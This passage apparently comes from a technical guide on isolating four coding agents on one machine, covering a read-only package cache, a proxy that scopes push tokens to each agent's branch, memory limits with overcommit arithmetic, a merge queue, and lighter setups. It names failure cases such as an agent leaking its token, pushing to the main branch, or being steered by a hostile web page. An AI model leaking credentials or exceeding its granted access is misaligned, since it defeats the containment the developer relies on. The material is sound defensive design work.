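| Package cache | One cache, read-only for the agents | An agent deletes or alters another's libraries | A bad package reaches all four agents |
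| Credentials | A proxy adds a token that can push only to the agent's own branch | An agent leaks the token or pushes to the main branch | An agent misuses what the token allows |
| Resource limits | 4 GB of memory per agent, 12 GB for all four, and equal shares of the processor | One agent starves the others or the developer's programs | A test is slow or runs out of memory and looks faulty |
| Merging | A queue that tests each branch with the latest main branch | Changes that fail their tests together reach the main branch | A fault that no test covers gets through |

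Clones suit this arrangement better than worktrees, although they take 3 GB more. With worktrees, all four containers would have to share one writable history folder, including its hooks.

The package cache can't start with everything agents will need. *Readie* (2026) examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents request new packages after their first step, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A separate program therefore has to add packages on request, and it can check them before adding them.

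The proxy should limit where it sends the token. In *Tracekit Box*, the proxy adds the token only to requests for named sites and removes it from replies. It also blocks requests that carry the token or its placeholder anywhere else, if it can read the traffic.

The four memory limits add up to 16 GB, although only 12 GB is available. This is reasonable if the agents' peaks seldom coincide. Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurred less than 2% of the time. As a simplification, suppose each agent needs 4 GB for 2% of the time and 185 MB otherwise. Two agents at their peak and two at rest need about 8.4 GB, which fits, but three at their peak need about 12.2 GB. If the peaks are independent, the probability that at least three coincide at a given moment is

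4 × 0.02³ × 0.98 + 0.02⁴ ≈ 0.003%

or about one second in nine hours. Real peaks are not independent, since a change to the main branch may lead all four agents to run the full tests at once. Allowing only two full test runs at a time would keep the total within the limit.

Equal shares of the processor let one agent use all eight cores while the others are idle. If an agent has to measure a program's speed, the developer should pause the others during the measurement.

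### When fewer layers are enough

Each layer takes work to set up, and many developers use no sandbox. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents in *SideKernel* and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The survey was informal and drew on a start-up community in Zurich, people at Georgia Tech and Prasakis's professional contacts, so the true share could be quite different. Respondents' problems included sharing files with the sandbox and setting up their tools and logins again.

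Research agents that only read the project don't need private copies or a merge queue. They can share one read-only folder, with a scratch folder for each agent. If someone else is editing the project, the shared folder should hold a fixed version so that all the agents read the same code. The agents should still have limited network access and no access to passwords, because a hostile web page can influence an agent even if it never edits a file.

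A developer who runs one agent at a time can also do without separate ports, databases and locks. But if the developer edits the same folder while the agent works, either can overwrite the other's changes. A command sandbox may be enough for trusted code if it blocks access to secrets. When a machine runs hostile code for different customers, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own command sandbox.

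The four-agent arrangement is not enough if the agents must also change a live service, such as a production database. The simplest remedy is to give one agent a token with write access to the database and the others read-only tokens. This prevents lost updates but not stale reads. If several agents must make changes, their tool calls need to pass through a program that detects conflicts, such as CoAgent.
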